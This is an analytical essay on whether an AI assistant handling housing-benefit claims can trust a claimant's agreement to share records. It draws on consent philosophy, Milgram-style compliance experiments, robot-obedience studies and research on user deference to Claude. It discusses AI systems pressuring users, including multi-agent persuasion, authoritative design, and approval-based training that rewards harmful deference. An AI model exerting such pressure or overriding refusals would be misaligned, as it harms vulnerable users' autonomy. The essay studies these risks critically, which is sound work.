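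The philosopher Serene Khader is more worried that outsiders will misread the choices of deprived people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that we believe the person might change if she examined it and experienced better conditions. Outsiders go wrong when they mistake the best of several bad options for what someone really prefers, overlook the trade-offs she faces, or take an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. In one of Khader's examples, a woman risks HIV rather than anger her husband by refusing unprotected sex. She does this to protect her income and physical safety, not because she has come to like the risk.

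Khader (2009) also argues against treating adaptive preferences as a lack of autonomy, partly because doing so gives public institutions poor practical guidance. The reviewer replies that a description can be true even if it gives poor practical guidance. That seems right, but an assistant has to act, and it may know a claimant only from a few messages, so it can't easily tell whether she has given up on privacy or has sensibly decided not to argue about it this week. If she is being sensible, she needs better options, and nobody should correct her preferences.

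### Interpretation instead of best interests

In disability rights law, *General comment No. 1* (2014) from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities sets a standard for cases where significant efforts have failed to establish what an adult wants. Whoever acts for the adult must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the adult's best interests.

Suppose a woman can no longer communicate after a stroke, and her son offers to manage her money. He is honest and good with figures, so an official judging her best interests might give him her bank details. But all her life she kept her finances private from her family, even when this cost her money. The best interpretation of her wishes is that she would want someone else to manage them. An official who goes by that interpretation has to reason from her values, including the ones that seem unwise.

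The housing claimant can speak for herself, so the standard doesn't apply to her directly, but some of the safeguards around it are still relevant. The Committee treats fear or manipulation between a person and her supporter as a sign of undue influence, but it requires any protection to respect her right to take risks and make mistakes. She must also be able to refuse support or end it. The Committee distrusts tests of mental capacity, in part because they rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind works. An AI that claimed to know what a claimant would want on reflection would be making an even larger assumption.

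Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the best interpretation can't just mean the most accurate one. Some accuracy is necessary, since "Do whatever you like" can come from a boss who trusts a subordinate or from a patient who distrusts a nurse and feels coerced, and only the context shows which. But interpreting people also changes them. In Skowron's example, a man isn't sure what he wants to eat, his friend mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and he decides that fish would be perfect. It would be odd to insist that he had wanted fish all along.

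Skowron's darker example is a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever the woman who depends on him or her shows independence, but never when she does something that makes her more dependent. Over the years this may destroy her will to be independent. An accurate report of her wishes at the end would not show what the carer had done to them. An assistant that helps someone work out what she would endorse could do the same damage, so its questions matter as well as its conclusions.

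### Consent that nobody gave

The best-known objection to relying on imagined agreement comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents or place in society. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, an owner who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Dworkin argues that a court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

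Dworkin's card game is closer to the housing claim. Two people are playing poker when they find that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand and says the other would have agreed to a rule requiring this before the game. Perhaps he would have, but only because he was keen to play and would have given in if his opponent had insisted. Dworkin thinks this gives him no reason to agree now. Likewise, a council can't justify reading a claimant's records by pointing out that she would have agreed under pressure.

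Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, this helps justify giving him one, because it shows what he was inclined to want at the time.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adds that hypothetical consent may not help justify treatment even in such cases. The patient would agree because she wants to live and cares about people and projects, and those seem to be reasons enough to treat her. Enoch still defends a limited role for hypothetical consent by distinguishing two things people value about autonomy. One is non-alienation, which is roughly that what happens to you fits your deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the say yourself. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. For example, if a patient's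 religion forbids transfusions, a doctor who gave her blood might save her life but violate her deepest commitments.

For the housing claimant, sovereignty is much of what is at stake. She is conscious, and the system can ask her. But unlike Dworkin's unwilling seller, she has said yes. An assistant could use its view of what she would endorse only to test the agreement she gave, not as a substitute for agreement. Dworkin's objection has much less force against this use.

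### A judge in its own cause

An AI that decides what people would endorse has a conflict of interest whenever it, or whoever runs it, wants something from them. The housing system would propose reading the records, decide that the claimant would approve, and then read them. Skowron quotes Adrian Ward's warning, made about human supporters, that a decision reflecting the supporter's views and values can pass for the person's own.

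It would also be hard to catch the system's mistakes. If it predicts that a claimant will refuse and she agrees, it was clearly wrong. But her refusal doesn't disprove a conclusion that she would agree if she were calm and well informed, because the system can attribute the refusal to fear. The commenter's plan to correct the model whenever behaviour departs from it therefore works for predicting behaviour, but doesn't show whether the model is right about what she would endorse on reflection.

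Asking people afterwards whether they approve helps a little. Malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh began demanding clean water after a government programme, and Nussbaum gives weight to the fact that they wouldn't have gone back to their old lives. But someone who has spent years with a persuasive assistant might approve of what it did because it had changed what she wanted.

Another commenter on Kumar's post would accept the risk. They would want a superintelligence aligned with them to keep them away from dangers too complex to understand, even without their consent. This is reasonable if the alignment is certain, but a claimant can't check that. The Committee would let outsiders challenge a human supporter who isn't following the person's wishes. The council could allow something similar by recording why its system predicted that a claimant would agree and letting an independent adviser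 see the record.

### A one-way rule

A simpler precaution is to let the assistant ask, wait or do less when it doubts that a person would endorse her yes on reflection. It may not override her no, however sure it is that she would endorse the action on reflection.

Under this rule, the assistant gains nothing from a self-serving guess that a person who has refused would really agree. The rule also reverses the habit of Skowron's carer, because the assistant questions a person when she goes along with it and leaves her alone when she refuses. Medicine has a similar asymmetry. Eyal writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that informed consent gives one patient a veto over some interventions even if many expert physicians disagree with her. Askell and colleagues likewise want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that make it more cautious.

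The rule has to define "no" and "doing less" carefully. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you mind if I read your statements?" is giving permission, so "no" has to mean any answer that keeps the assistant out of something that is theirs to control. "Doing less" has to mean taking less from the person, not helping them less. Otherwise, a council that wanted to cut its housing bill could gain from a system that doubted every yes and let the claims lapse.

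Mill's unsafe bridge is a harder test. In Enoch's version, someone sees you about to cross but can't warn you because you share no language, so he holds you back without your consent. A strict one-way rule seems to forbid this. An assistant can usually explain the danger without overriding anyone. But suppose a claimant has told the system not to send her form before Monday, the council moves the deadline to tonight, and she isn't answering. She would almost certainly want the form sent tonight.

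The best solution is to ask her in advance. The Committee recommends advance planning, in which people state what they want others to do if they later can't communicate, and decide when those instructions take effect. The system could ask at the start whether it may send the form if a deadline changes and it can't reach her, and a yes would be actual consent. Without an answer, the system should ask an official to extend the deadline. If nobody can extend it, she may lose the claim because of the rule.

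Doubting a person's agreement can do just as much harm as trusting it. Askell and colleagues argue that being unhelpful is never trivially safe. Suppose the rules for a housing claim require three months of statements, the rent is due on Friday, and 100 claimants have written "ok, whatever you need" under pressure. On the earlier invented figures, about 48 of them would rather not share. Assume that reading the statements does one unit of harm to each of those 48, and that missing the rent does 20 units of harm to a claimant. If checking with everyone delays the claims so that five people miss their rent, it does 100 units of harm to prevent at most 48.

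The system should then act on the yes. The appeal to reflection supports this, since most of the 48 would presumably still choose to share their statements to keep their homes. The limits in the rewritten request, including the chance to withdraw, would still apply.

If a claimant in the same position says no, and the council may read her statements only with her agreement, the system must not read them. It should tell her plainly that the claim will fail without them, look for other evidence that the council might accept, and pass the case to an official who can make an exception. She may still lose the benefit, perhaps because of a distrust she would give up on calm reflection. Reading the statements anyway would get her rent paid, but it would also give every claimant who heard about it good reason to believe that refusing is futile. The council could then infer less from a claimant's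 agreement.

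## How often people agree to what they do not want, with human and machine askers

How much a council should doubt a yes depends largely on the share of unwilling people who say yes anyway. In the invented example of 200 claimants, 10 of the 100 unwilling ones agreed when they felt free to refuse, and 90 agreed under pressure. If the real figure is near 10%, the system can usually trust a yes, and checking will mostly delay people who meant it. If it is near 90%, a yes is almost no evidence of what the person wants.

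Nobody seems to have measured how often people agree to things they do not want when the asker is an AI system they depend on. But for more than sixty years, psychologists have studied how often people comply with unwelcome requests from other people, and more recently they have studied requests from robots and chatbots. Compliance means doing what one is asked when one could have refused. Some people comply gladly, so a high compliance rate does not by itself mean that much of the agreement is unreliable.

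### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram invited members of the public to Yale for what he called a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each participant to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but participants heard him protest. If they hesitated, the experimenter told them to continue, and eventually said they had no other choice. In this version of the experiment, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts.

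Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went that far, but the rate varied greatly with the experiment's setup.

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
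| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the room and told the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Learner was the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose how strong the shocks should be | 1 of 40 |

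The last row comes closest to showing what people wanted. When people chose the shock level themselves, only one of 40 went to the maximum, so nearly all of the 25 who did so in the standard version would not have chosen to. On these small numbers, about six in ten of the people who would not have chosen to give the maximum shock gave it when the experimenter told them to.

Haslam and colleagues found that people were less likely to keep obeying if the experimenter was absent, lacked legitimacy, gave no explicit direction or disagreed with a colleague. The housing system resembles an absent experimenter in that nobody stands over the claimant while she types, but it has the council's legitimacy and its requests are explicit.

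Milgram thought that people who obeyed had stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter. Some psychologists now think these people obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims, an account called engaged followership. In *Obedience to Authority*, an overview of this research, Uzelac and Yang note that Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and tried to help the learner by stressing the right answers. People who had stopped feeling responsible would be unlikely to do that. Uzelac and Yang also describe later work in which appeals to the value of the science led people to continue, while more forceful orders made them less likely to comply.

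The evidence for engaged followership is suggestive at best. *Shock Treatment* describes an early test in which people read about the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. The estimates closely matched how many people had obeyed in each version, but Milgram never measured identification, so the test relies on guesses about people the raters never met. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) used an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, participants who thought they were advancing neuroscience continued longer than those who thought they were advancing social science, but a third study did not reproduce the difference.

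The disagreement matters for consent because someone who shares the asker's aims may sincerely agree to something unpleasant. A claimant who hates showing anyone her bank statements may still agree to show them because she thinks the council ought to check for fraud. Her agreement then reflects her own view of what should happen, which it would not if she agreed only because something official told her to.

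Regardless of this dispute, Milgram's results are a poor guide to consent. His participants were told to shock someone else, whereas the claimant is giving up something of her own. His experimenter also kept pressing people who tried to stop, which a court would regard as coercive if a police officer did it.

### A request to unlock a phone

Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, designed a request without either of these features. They were interested in American police searches, where an officer with no warrant and no grounds for suspicion may search someone who voluntarily agrees. Judges tend to infer that people felt free to refuse if the officer asked politely.

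Student experimenters in ordinary clothes asked 209 people in a university laboratory to hand over their unlocked phones, which the experimenter would take out of the room. Schlund and colleagues later reused this request. Another 194 people read about the request and predicted what they would do. The intrusion was serious because, in the first of the two studies, 78% of participants used their phones for banking and half kept passwords or similar information on them.

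| | First study | Second study, ordinary request | Second study, told they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over the phone | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Predicted that they would | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| Predicted that a reasonable person would | 14% | 27% | 39% |

In the first study, 100 of 103 people handed over their phones. More than half did so without hesitating, and only two voiced unease or objection. They also felt less free to refuse than the predictors expected to feel (3.3 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

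In the second study, experimenters told some people that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of these people, 81% thought they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of those who heard only the request. Most people who were told this and believed it still handed over their phones. Compliance was 83% among people who were told and 90% among those who were not, a difference that chance could explain, and being told did not make people feel significantly freer. With about 50 people in each group, the study can't rule out that telling people reduced compliance by as much as 20 percentage points.

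The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009. Uzelac and Yang report that he told participants several times that they could withdraw and keep their payment. Even so, 70% continued past the learner's protest at 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, and chance could explain the difference.

So fear of a penalty can't be the main reason why the students complied. Sommers and Bohns suggest three others:

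- They may have treated the experimenter as an authority, though a fellow student in street clothes isn't much of one.
- They may have wanted to avoid giving offence, since refusing implies that the asker is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper.
- They may have complied without thinking. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people queuing for a photocopier let someone go first as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one.

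The second reason may apply less to software. Sommers and Bohns note that people comply less with requests made by flyer or email than in person, and that fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed when the experimenter gave instructions by phone. A claimant typing to the council's system has nobody's feelings to protect, but she could easily agree without thinking, especially if she has already approved a dozen requests that morning.

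People may also disbelieve an assurance. Sommers and Bohns describe research in Ohio, where the state began requiring police to tell motorists they were free to leave before asking to search their cars. Consent rates did not fall. Many motorists later said they had expected the police to search them whatever they answered, and the police did search some who refused. The motorists' sense of futility was partly accurate, and better wording would not have removed it.

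### How many of them minded

Sommers and Bohns think psychological pressure best explains the students' compliance. They can't rule out that the students were happy to hand over their phones, but they consider it unlikely. Their first reason is that students who had received the request thought a reasonable person would be less likely to comply than they had been, and would feel slightly freer to refuse. Another is that most of the participants who only predicted compliance disliked the idea of handing over a phone.

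If the predictions in the first study accurately measure what people wanted, about 28 in every 100 students were willing and 72 were not. Assuming all the willing students said yes, about 69 of the 72 unwilling ones (96%) did too. A yes would then raise the chance that a particular student was willing only from 28% to about 29%, making it even less informative than a yes in the invented example of claimants under pressure.

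By a different measure, unwilling agreement was much less common. In the second study, 17 of the 91 people who handed over an unlocked phone said afterwards that a reasonable person would not have done so. If those 17 were the unwilling ones, assuming that everyone who agreed was willing would have been correct about four times in five.

The true figure is probably somewhere between these. Predictors may have exaggerated how much they would mind, because the request sounds more sinister in a written description than from a fellow student in a supervised laboratory. Sommers and Bohns note that participants may also have trusted the university to prevent anything terrible. The second measure could err in the other direction, since a student might think it reasonable to comply and still wish nobody had asked. Students were not asked in either case whether they wanted the experimenter to have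 the phone.

High compliance outside the laboratory is just as hard to interpret. Sommers and Bohns cite records from Los Angeles in which police asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search and 16,225 agreed. In other American studies, 85% to 90% agreed. Some of these drivers presumably had something to hide, so it is hard to believe that they all wanted a search. But the officers had far more power than an undergraduate, so we can't tell from these figures how much people would yield to someone with no power.

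### Judging the pressure from outside

The gap between what people predict and what they do seems robust. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, ran three more experiments. In the first, the experimenter asked to read the search history on people's phones. Of the people asked to predict their response, 27% said they would allow it, but 92% of those who received the request complied. The gap appeared again when experimenters asked to search bags, and in a more representative sample than the earlier student groups.

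Paying people to guess accurately did not close the gap between predicted and actual compliance. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports that about 95% of people complied, while predictors guessed 44% on average. Even people who had just received the request themselves guessed only 67%. People who have given in to pressure may still overestimate how many others would resist it.

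Like the predictors, the designers of a housing system can read the request at their desks, imagine declining it, and conclude that a claimant could do the same. An official who later reads the transcript will see a polite question and a prompt "ok", much as a judge sees a polite officer and a cooperative driver. The designers and the official are both likely to overestimate how free the claimant felt to refuse. This is a reason not to let either decide by intuition whether a request pressures people, though it doesn't show that a particular claimant was unwilling.

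### Robots that give orders

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a milder version of Milgram's procedure in which either a professor or a humanoid robot gave the instructions. The shock generator had ten buttons and supposedly went up to 150 volts. According to Science in Poland, 90% of participants in each group pressed all ten. Two people in each group refused, all late in the procedure.

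Each group had only 20 people, so this is weak evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. Participants may also have been obeying the university that had put the robot in charge. The result would still be relevant to the housing claim, since a claimant may obey the council's software because it belongs to the council.

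A later experiment by some of the same researchers measured persistence at harmless, extremely dull work. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, and a robot or a human encouraged them when they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports 63% obedience to the robot and 75% to the human, but doesn't explain how obedience was scored. The earlier figure is the share of people who followed every instruction to hurt someone, so the two results aren't directly comparable, even though they seem to contradict each other.

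The participants' output is easier to interpret. They changed an average of 355 files under human supervision and 224 under the robot's, about 37% fewer. People who don't openly refuse a machine may still put less effort into obeying it. Similarly, a reluctant claimant could agree to send her statements and then never send them, and the council might record her refusal as a late reply.

Earlier work at the University of Manitoba comes closer to establishing that people wanted to stop, which neither Polish experiment does. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* describes an experiment with both human and robot experimenters, and concludes that a robot can at least pressure people into continuing a highly tedious task. The main result, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, is that a small, childlike robot got 46% of participants to rename files for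 80 minutes, even after they had indicated that they wanted to quit.

This is the clearest evidence here that people will do what a machine tells them even after showing that they would rather not. It is also evidence of resistance, since more than half of the participants did not last the 80 minutes, and some of those who did had first argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work. CTV News' *Would you take orders from a robot?* describes a video in which visibly frustrated participants argue as the robot assigns them more files. A claimant who typed "do you really need all of that?" before agreeing would be showing similar reluctance, and the system would have less reason to take her yes at face value.

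*Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, by Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, describes a related experiment in which, again, about half of people continued after saying they wanted to stop. The experiment detected no effect of the robot's physical form, or of whether people thought it was acting autonomously. Obedience seemed to depend more on how much authority people thought the robot had. If so, software with no body could exert similar pressure on people who think it has authority.

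### Whether people accept a machine's authority

People don't always accept a robot's authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, people complied more with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, but in another they complied more with a robot that had no special authority. The review also cites evidence that people are less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administers.

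Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot advised people who had answered a question once. People took its advice more readily when the researchers presented it as a peer than when they presented it as an authority, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One of them, Shane Saunderson, suggests that people follow an authority only if they consider it legitimate.

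Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, which reports three experiments with 431 people. In the first two, people complied more when the robot had a good claim to be in charge, such as greater competence or selection by a fair procedure. In the third, the researchers gave no such justification, and people saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, which accounted for their lower compliance with it.

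These experiments are unusual because the leader had some real power. It controlled the final decision and the division of bonuses, so a participant might have expected to lose money by disagreeing. But the collaboration was an online simulation with a virtual robot, and participants allocated resources rather than giving up anything private.

The housing system probably has more legitimacy than a robot a researcher has just declared the boss, because the council is entitled to assess claims. Cao and colleagues' results would then suggest more compliance, but not necessarily less reliable agreement, since a claimant who thinks the council has a right to ask may mind less about answering. The danger is that she will see requests outside that right as equally legitimate, such as sharing her records to help train the software.

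### A costly rule attributed to ChatGPT

The largest of these experiments on compliance with machines, reported in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), was run online with 977 Americans and no robot. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the coins that were left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed it gave up at least $1.20 of a possible $2.

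The rule served no purpose, and breaking it harmed nobody and brought no penalty. Participants had to answer questions correctly to show that they understood the payments. The researchers told half of them that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that another person on the recruitment site had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. Given the size of the groups, a true difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely.

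This happened even though people felt less close to ChatGPT (3.9 on an 11-point scale) than to a fellow participant (5.7). Within each group, people who felt closer to the rule-setter were more inclined to follow the rule if they thought others followed it or would disapprove of breaking it. Suri and colleagues distinguish this compliance from trust. Someone can rely on a machine's advice without thinking it has the right to tell her what to do.

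This result is hard to explain by embarrassment, one of the better explanations for what happened with the phones, because nobody was watching and no asker was present to take offence. It suggests that some people will follow an official-looking instruction even when it comes from an AI and costs them money. But the people who followed the rule may not have been reluctant. Some of them may like following rules, and $1.20 is little to give up for that. The researchers also displayed the rule in both groups, so participants may have been following what they took to be the experiment's instructions, without much caring who wrote them.

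### Several agents at once

An AI system can also put several agents into one conversation. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents, using the same arguments each time. People felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one, and their opinions moved further toward the agents' position. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants facing five rejected the arguments and moved the other way.

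Agreement among five human experts might deserve weight because each may know something different, but five agents running on the same model are barely more informative than one. If a council's software presented a "benefits adviser", a "fraud checker" and a "case manager" that all recommended sharing bank records, the claimant would face group pressure without the benefit of independent judgments.

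It also matters whether people in that position change their minds or only say they agree. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, distinguish the two in an experiment with 127 people. They call outward agreement "compliance", a narrower use of the word than the one here, and a change of belief "conversion". A claimant who only goes along with three agents is still unwilling, so her yes is misleading. But if the agents convert her, her yes accurately reports what she now wants, and the only possible objection is to how they changed her mind.

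### Embarrassment and dependence

People may feel less of this pressure from machines than from other people. Across four studies, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found that people were more inclined to behave unethically as customers when they dealt with an AI or a robot, because they expected to feel less guilty about it. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the effect. Refusing a machine is different from cheating it, but someone who expects to feel little guilt about cheating it will probably feel little about refusing it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner may be harder to refuse than a plain form.

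In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues aim to design a robot that seems to deserve respect in its own right, so that people comply with it more. That could be useful in an evacuation. In software that asks for bank records, the same design would make refusing harder for the claimant but give them no better reason to agree.

These findings mostly concern the awkwardness of refusing, which is only one part of c in the model of a pressured yes. Another part is the claimant's fear that she won't be able to pay her rent, and she may be just as afraid when software asks. The students with the phones had little to lose, and most of the robots could not punish anyone. Only Cao and colleagues gave the machine control over something participants wanted, a bonus.

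These experiments can't show either that people feel free to refuse an AI that has power over them or that most people who agree are unwilling. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust, and that people who comply usually say, when asked, that they trusted the system. Researchers can therefore interpret the same behaviour as trust in one experiment and submission in another, unless they find out separately what the participants wanted.

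### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would first ask participants privately, without the asker seeing their answers, whether they want to share something personal, such as a month of bank transactions. A person in the room would then ask some participants for it, a person typing would ask others, and an AI would ask the rest. In half of each group, the asker would also decide whether the participant received a bonus. The main result would be how many of the people who had privately said no then said yes to the asker.

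Suppose 15% of participants who did not want to agree did so anyway when the AI had no control over their bonus, and 20% when it did. Taking people at their word would then look reasonable for most requests. If the figures were 15% and 80%, the asker's power would be causing most of the unwanted agreement, and a council should discount a yes from anyone whose claim is still undecided. If 80% agreed in both cases, the cause would more likely be habit or deference, and promising people that they could safely refuse would do little good. Comparing the AI with the person typing would show whether being asked by a machine mattered, and comparing the two human askers would show how much of the pressure came from being in the same room.

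The bonus would have to be small, because an experimenter can ethically put a few pounds at risk but not somebody's home. Even a well-run experiment would therefore probably underestimate how often frightened claimants agree to what they do not want.

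## Deference and resignation among people who use AI

Outside the laboratory, many people already consult AI about their health, money and homes. Researchers have begun to study these users, and disagree about how much power they feel they have. Some describe users who call a chatbot their master, or who have given up trying to control what technology companies know about them. Others describe people who check a chatbot's answers, laugh at its mistakes and switch to another one when it gets stuck. A system has less reason to doubt people's agreement when they treat AI as a tool they can ignore.

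The same person can have control over AI in one respect and little in another. Somebody who uses ChatGPT at home can stop whenever she likes, but she has much less say over what the company does with her conversations. If she claims housing benefit, she can't opt out of the council's software, even if she has a low opinion of it. A study of powerlessness therefore needs to specify whether people feel powerless toward an assistant, the company that runs it, or an institution that uses it.

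### Treating an AI as a superior

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and another rated the rest.

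The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They also rated circumstances that might make these outcomes more likely, including authority projection (treating the AI as a superior whose guidance is definitive) and vulnerability (distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval). The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

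| Rating | Authority projection | Share of conversations | Vulnerability | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes calls the AI the expert on a subject | 1 in 175 | Under some stress but coping, with support | 1 in 40 |
| Moderate | Regularly puts the AI's judgment above their own | 1 in 8,500 | In acute distress, facing major disruption, or less able to decide | 1 in 55 |
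| Severe | Treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 | In acute crisis or immediate danger | 1 in 300 |

In this sample, about 5,000 conversations showed severe vulnerability and fewer than 400 showed severe authority projection. The second figure is probably too high, because the rating model wrongly counted many conversations in which the user played the superior and made the AI say "Master". Other flagged conversations were role-play, in which calling an AI "Master" may be weak evidence of who is really in charge.

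The ratings are also fairly rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human rating for every conversation not rated severe.

These numbers support the view that most people use an assistant as a tool. They are less informative about vulnerable people, because vulnerability describes a person's circumstances and not their relationship with the AI. A claimant who is behind on her rent might count as moderately vulnerable and still have a low opinion of the chatbot's intelligence.

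The 1 in 3,900 figure is also not an estimate of how often people agree to things they do not want. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and in most of the troubling ones the user was asking the AI for something. If an assistant had asked for bank records in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations and 900 users had reluctantly agreed, the overall rates would not have changed much. A reply such as "Ok, whatever you need" would also probably not have counted as submission to a divine authority.

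### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues judge deference by where it leads and do not think it is harmful in itself. Children reasonably defer to their parents, patients treat doctors as authorities, and some adults choose relationships in which someone else is in charge. A patient is no worse off for following her doctor's advice if it serves what she cares about, but the doctor's control over her prescriptions and her understanding of her own health creates an opportunity for harm. Raz's reason for accepting authority is similar, since it also depends on whether a person does better by following it.

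Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, the study found that signs of actual harm were more common the more the user treated the AI as an authority. Authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest links to these signs. Some users expressed regret after sending a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote. They came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Other users had acted on a false belief that the AI had confirmed, and most of them showed no regret.

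This doesn't establish that deference causes regret. A person going through a painful break-up may be more likely both to ask an AI what to do and to regret whatever she does. Deference and regret also both have more chances to appear in a long conversation. But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they must have missed many people who had regrets and never came back to say so.

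Users' ratings of their conversations are perhaps more worrying. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but above average when they had acted on false beliefs, presumably because users still held those beliefs.

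These ratings matter because developers can use people's approval to train a model. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to write an angry message to a sister, and 80 of them give the result a thumbs-up. If 30 of the 80 later regret sending it but only three return to say so, the developer records 80 approvals and three complaints. A model trained on those records would learn to write angry messages. Checking whether anyone felt pressured to approve would not help, because all 80 approvals were sincere when given and the regret came later.

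Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training rewards answers that encourage harmful deference. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. Choosing answers by score barely changed how often they encouraged deference. Although users seem to like such answers, the preference model neither favored nor penalized them much.

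Sharma and colleagues also mention a more charitable interpretation of the ratings, which is that people may really want to defer. Anthropic stresses that users were not being passively manipulated. They asked what to do, or for a message they could send, and the AI obliged. This is a fair argument for taking people at their word. But a person who asks for a script has at least decided to ask, whereas the housing claimant was answering someone else's request.

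### How closely people examine advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how people respond to advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but changed their judgments just as much after AI advice as after human advice. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and how far it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they thought it was.

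In the third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its advice. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons may have made people less willing to follow the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough.

This is some evidence against the idea that people simply submit to AI, but it should reassure the council only a little. A claimant who rejects absurd reasons would probably object if the system asked for her holiday photos to assess her housing benefit. But she could easily accept a request for five years of bank statements, because it sounds like something a council might need, even though three months would be enough. The people in Langer's photocopier queue similarly accepted an empty reason that sounded like a real one.

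People may defer to AI systems because the systems look more knowledgeable than they are. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses systems that display the steps by which they supposedly reached an answer. It suggests that these steps make a system seem to understand what it is doing, and that people defer mainly because they then regard it as an authority with superior judgment. On this account, deference becomes a problem when the system hasn't earned that authority. The housing system may have earned it on which documents prove income, but not on whether the claimant should let the council use her records to improve its software.

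A survey suggests that many Americans do think AI has superior judgment, but that they check it anyway. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report on a nationally representative sample of 1,505 adults, whom Elon University surveyed in May 2026. It included 1,163 people who used chatbots. Of these users:

- 56% thought AI models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in early 2025.
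- 73% followed AI recommendations at least sometimes.
- 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers.
- 22% had felt manipulated.
- 66% checked answers against other sources, and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly.

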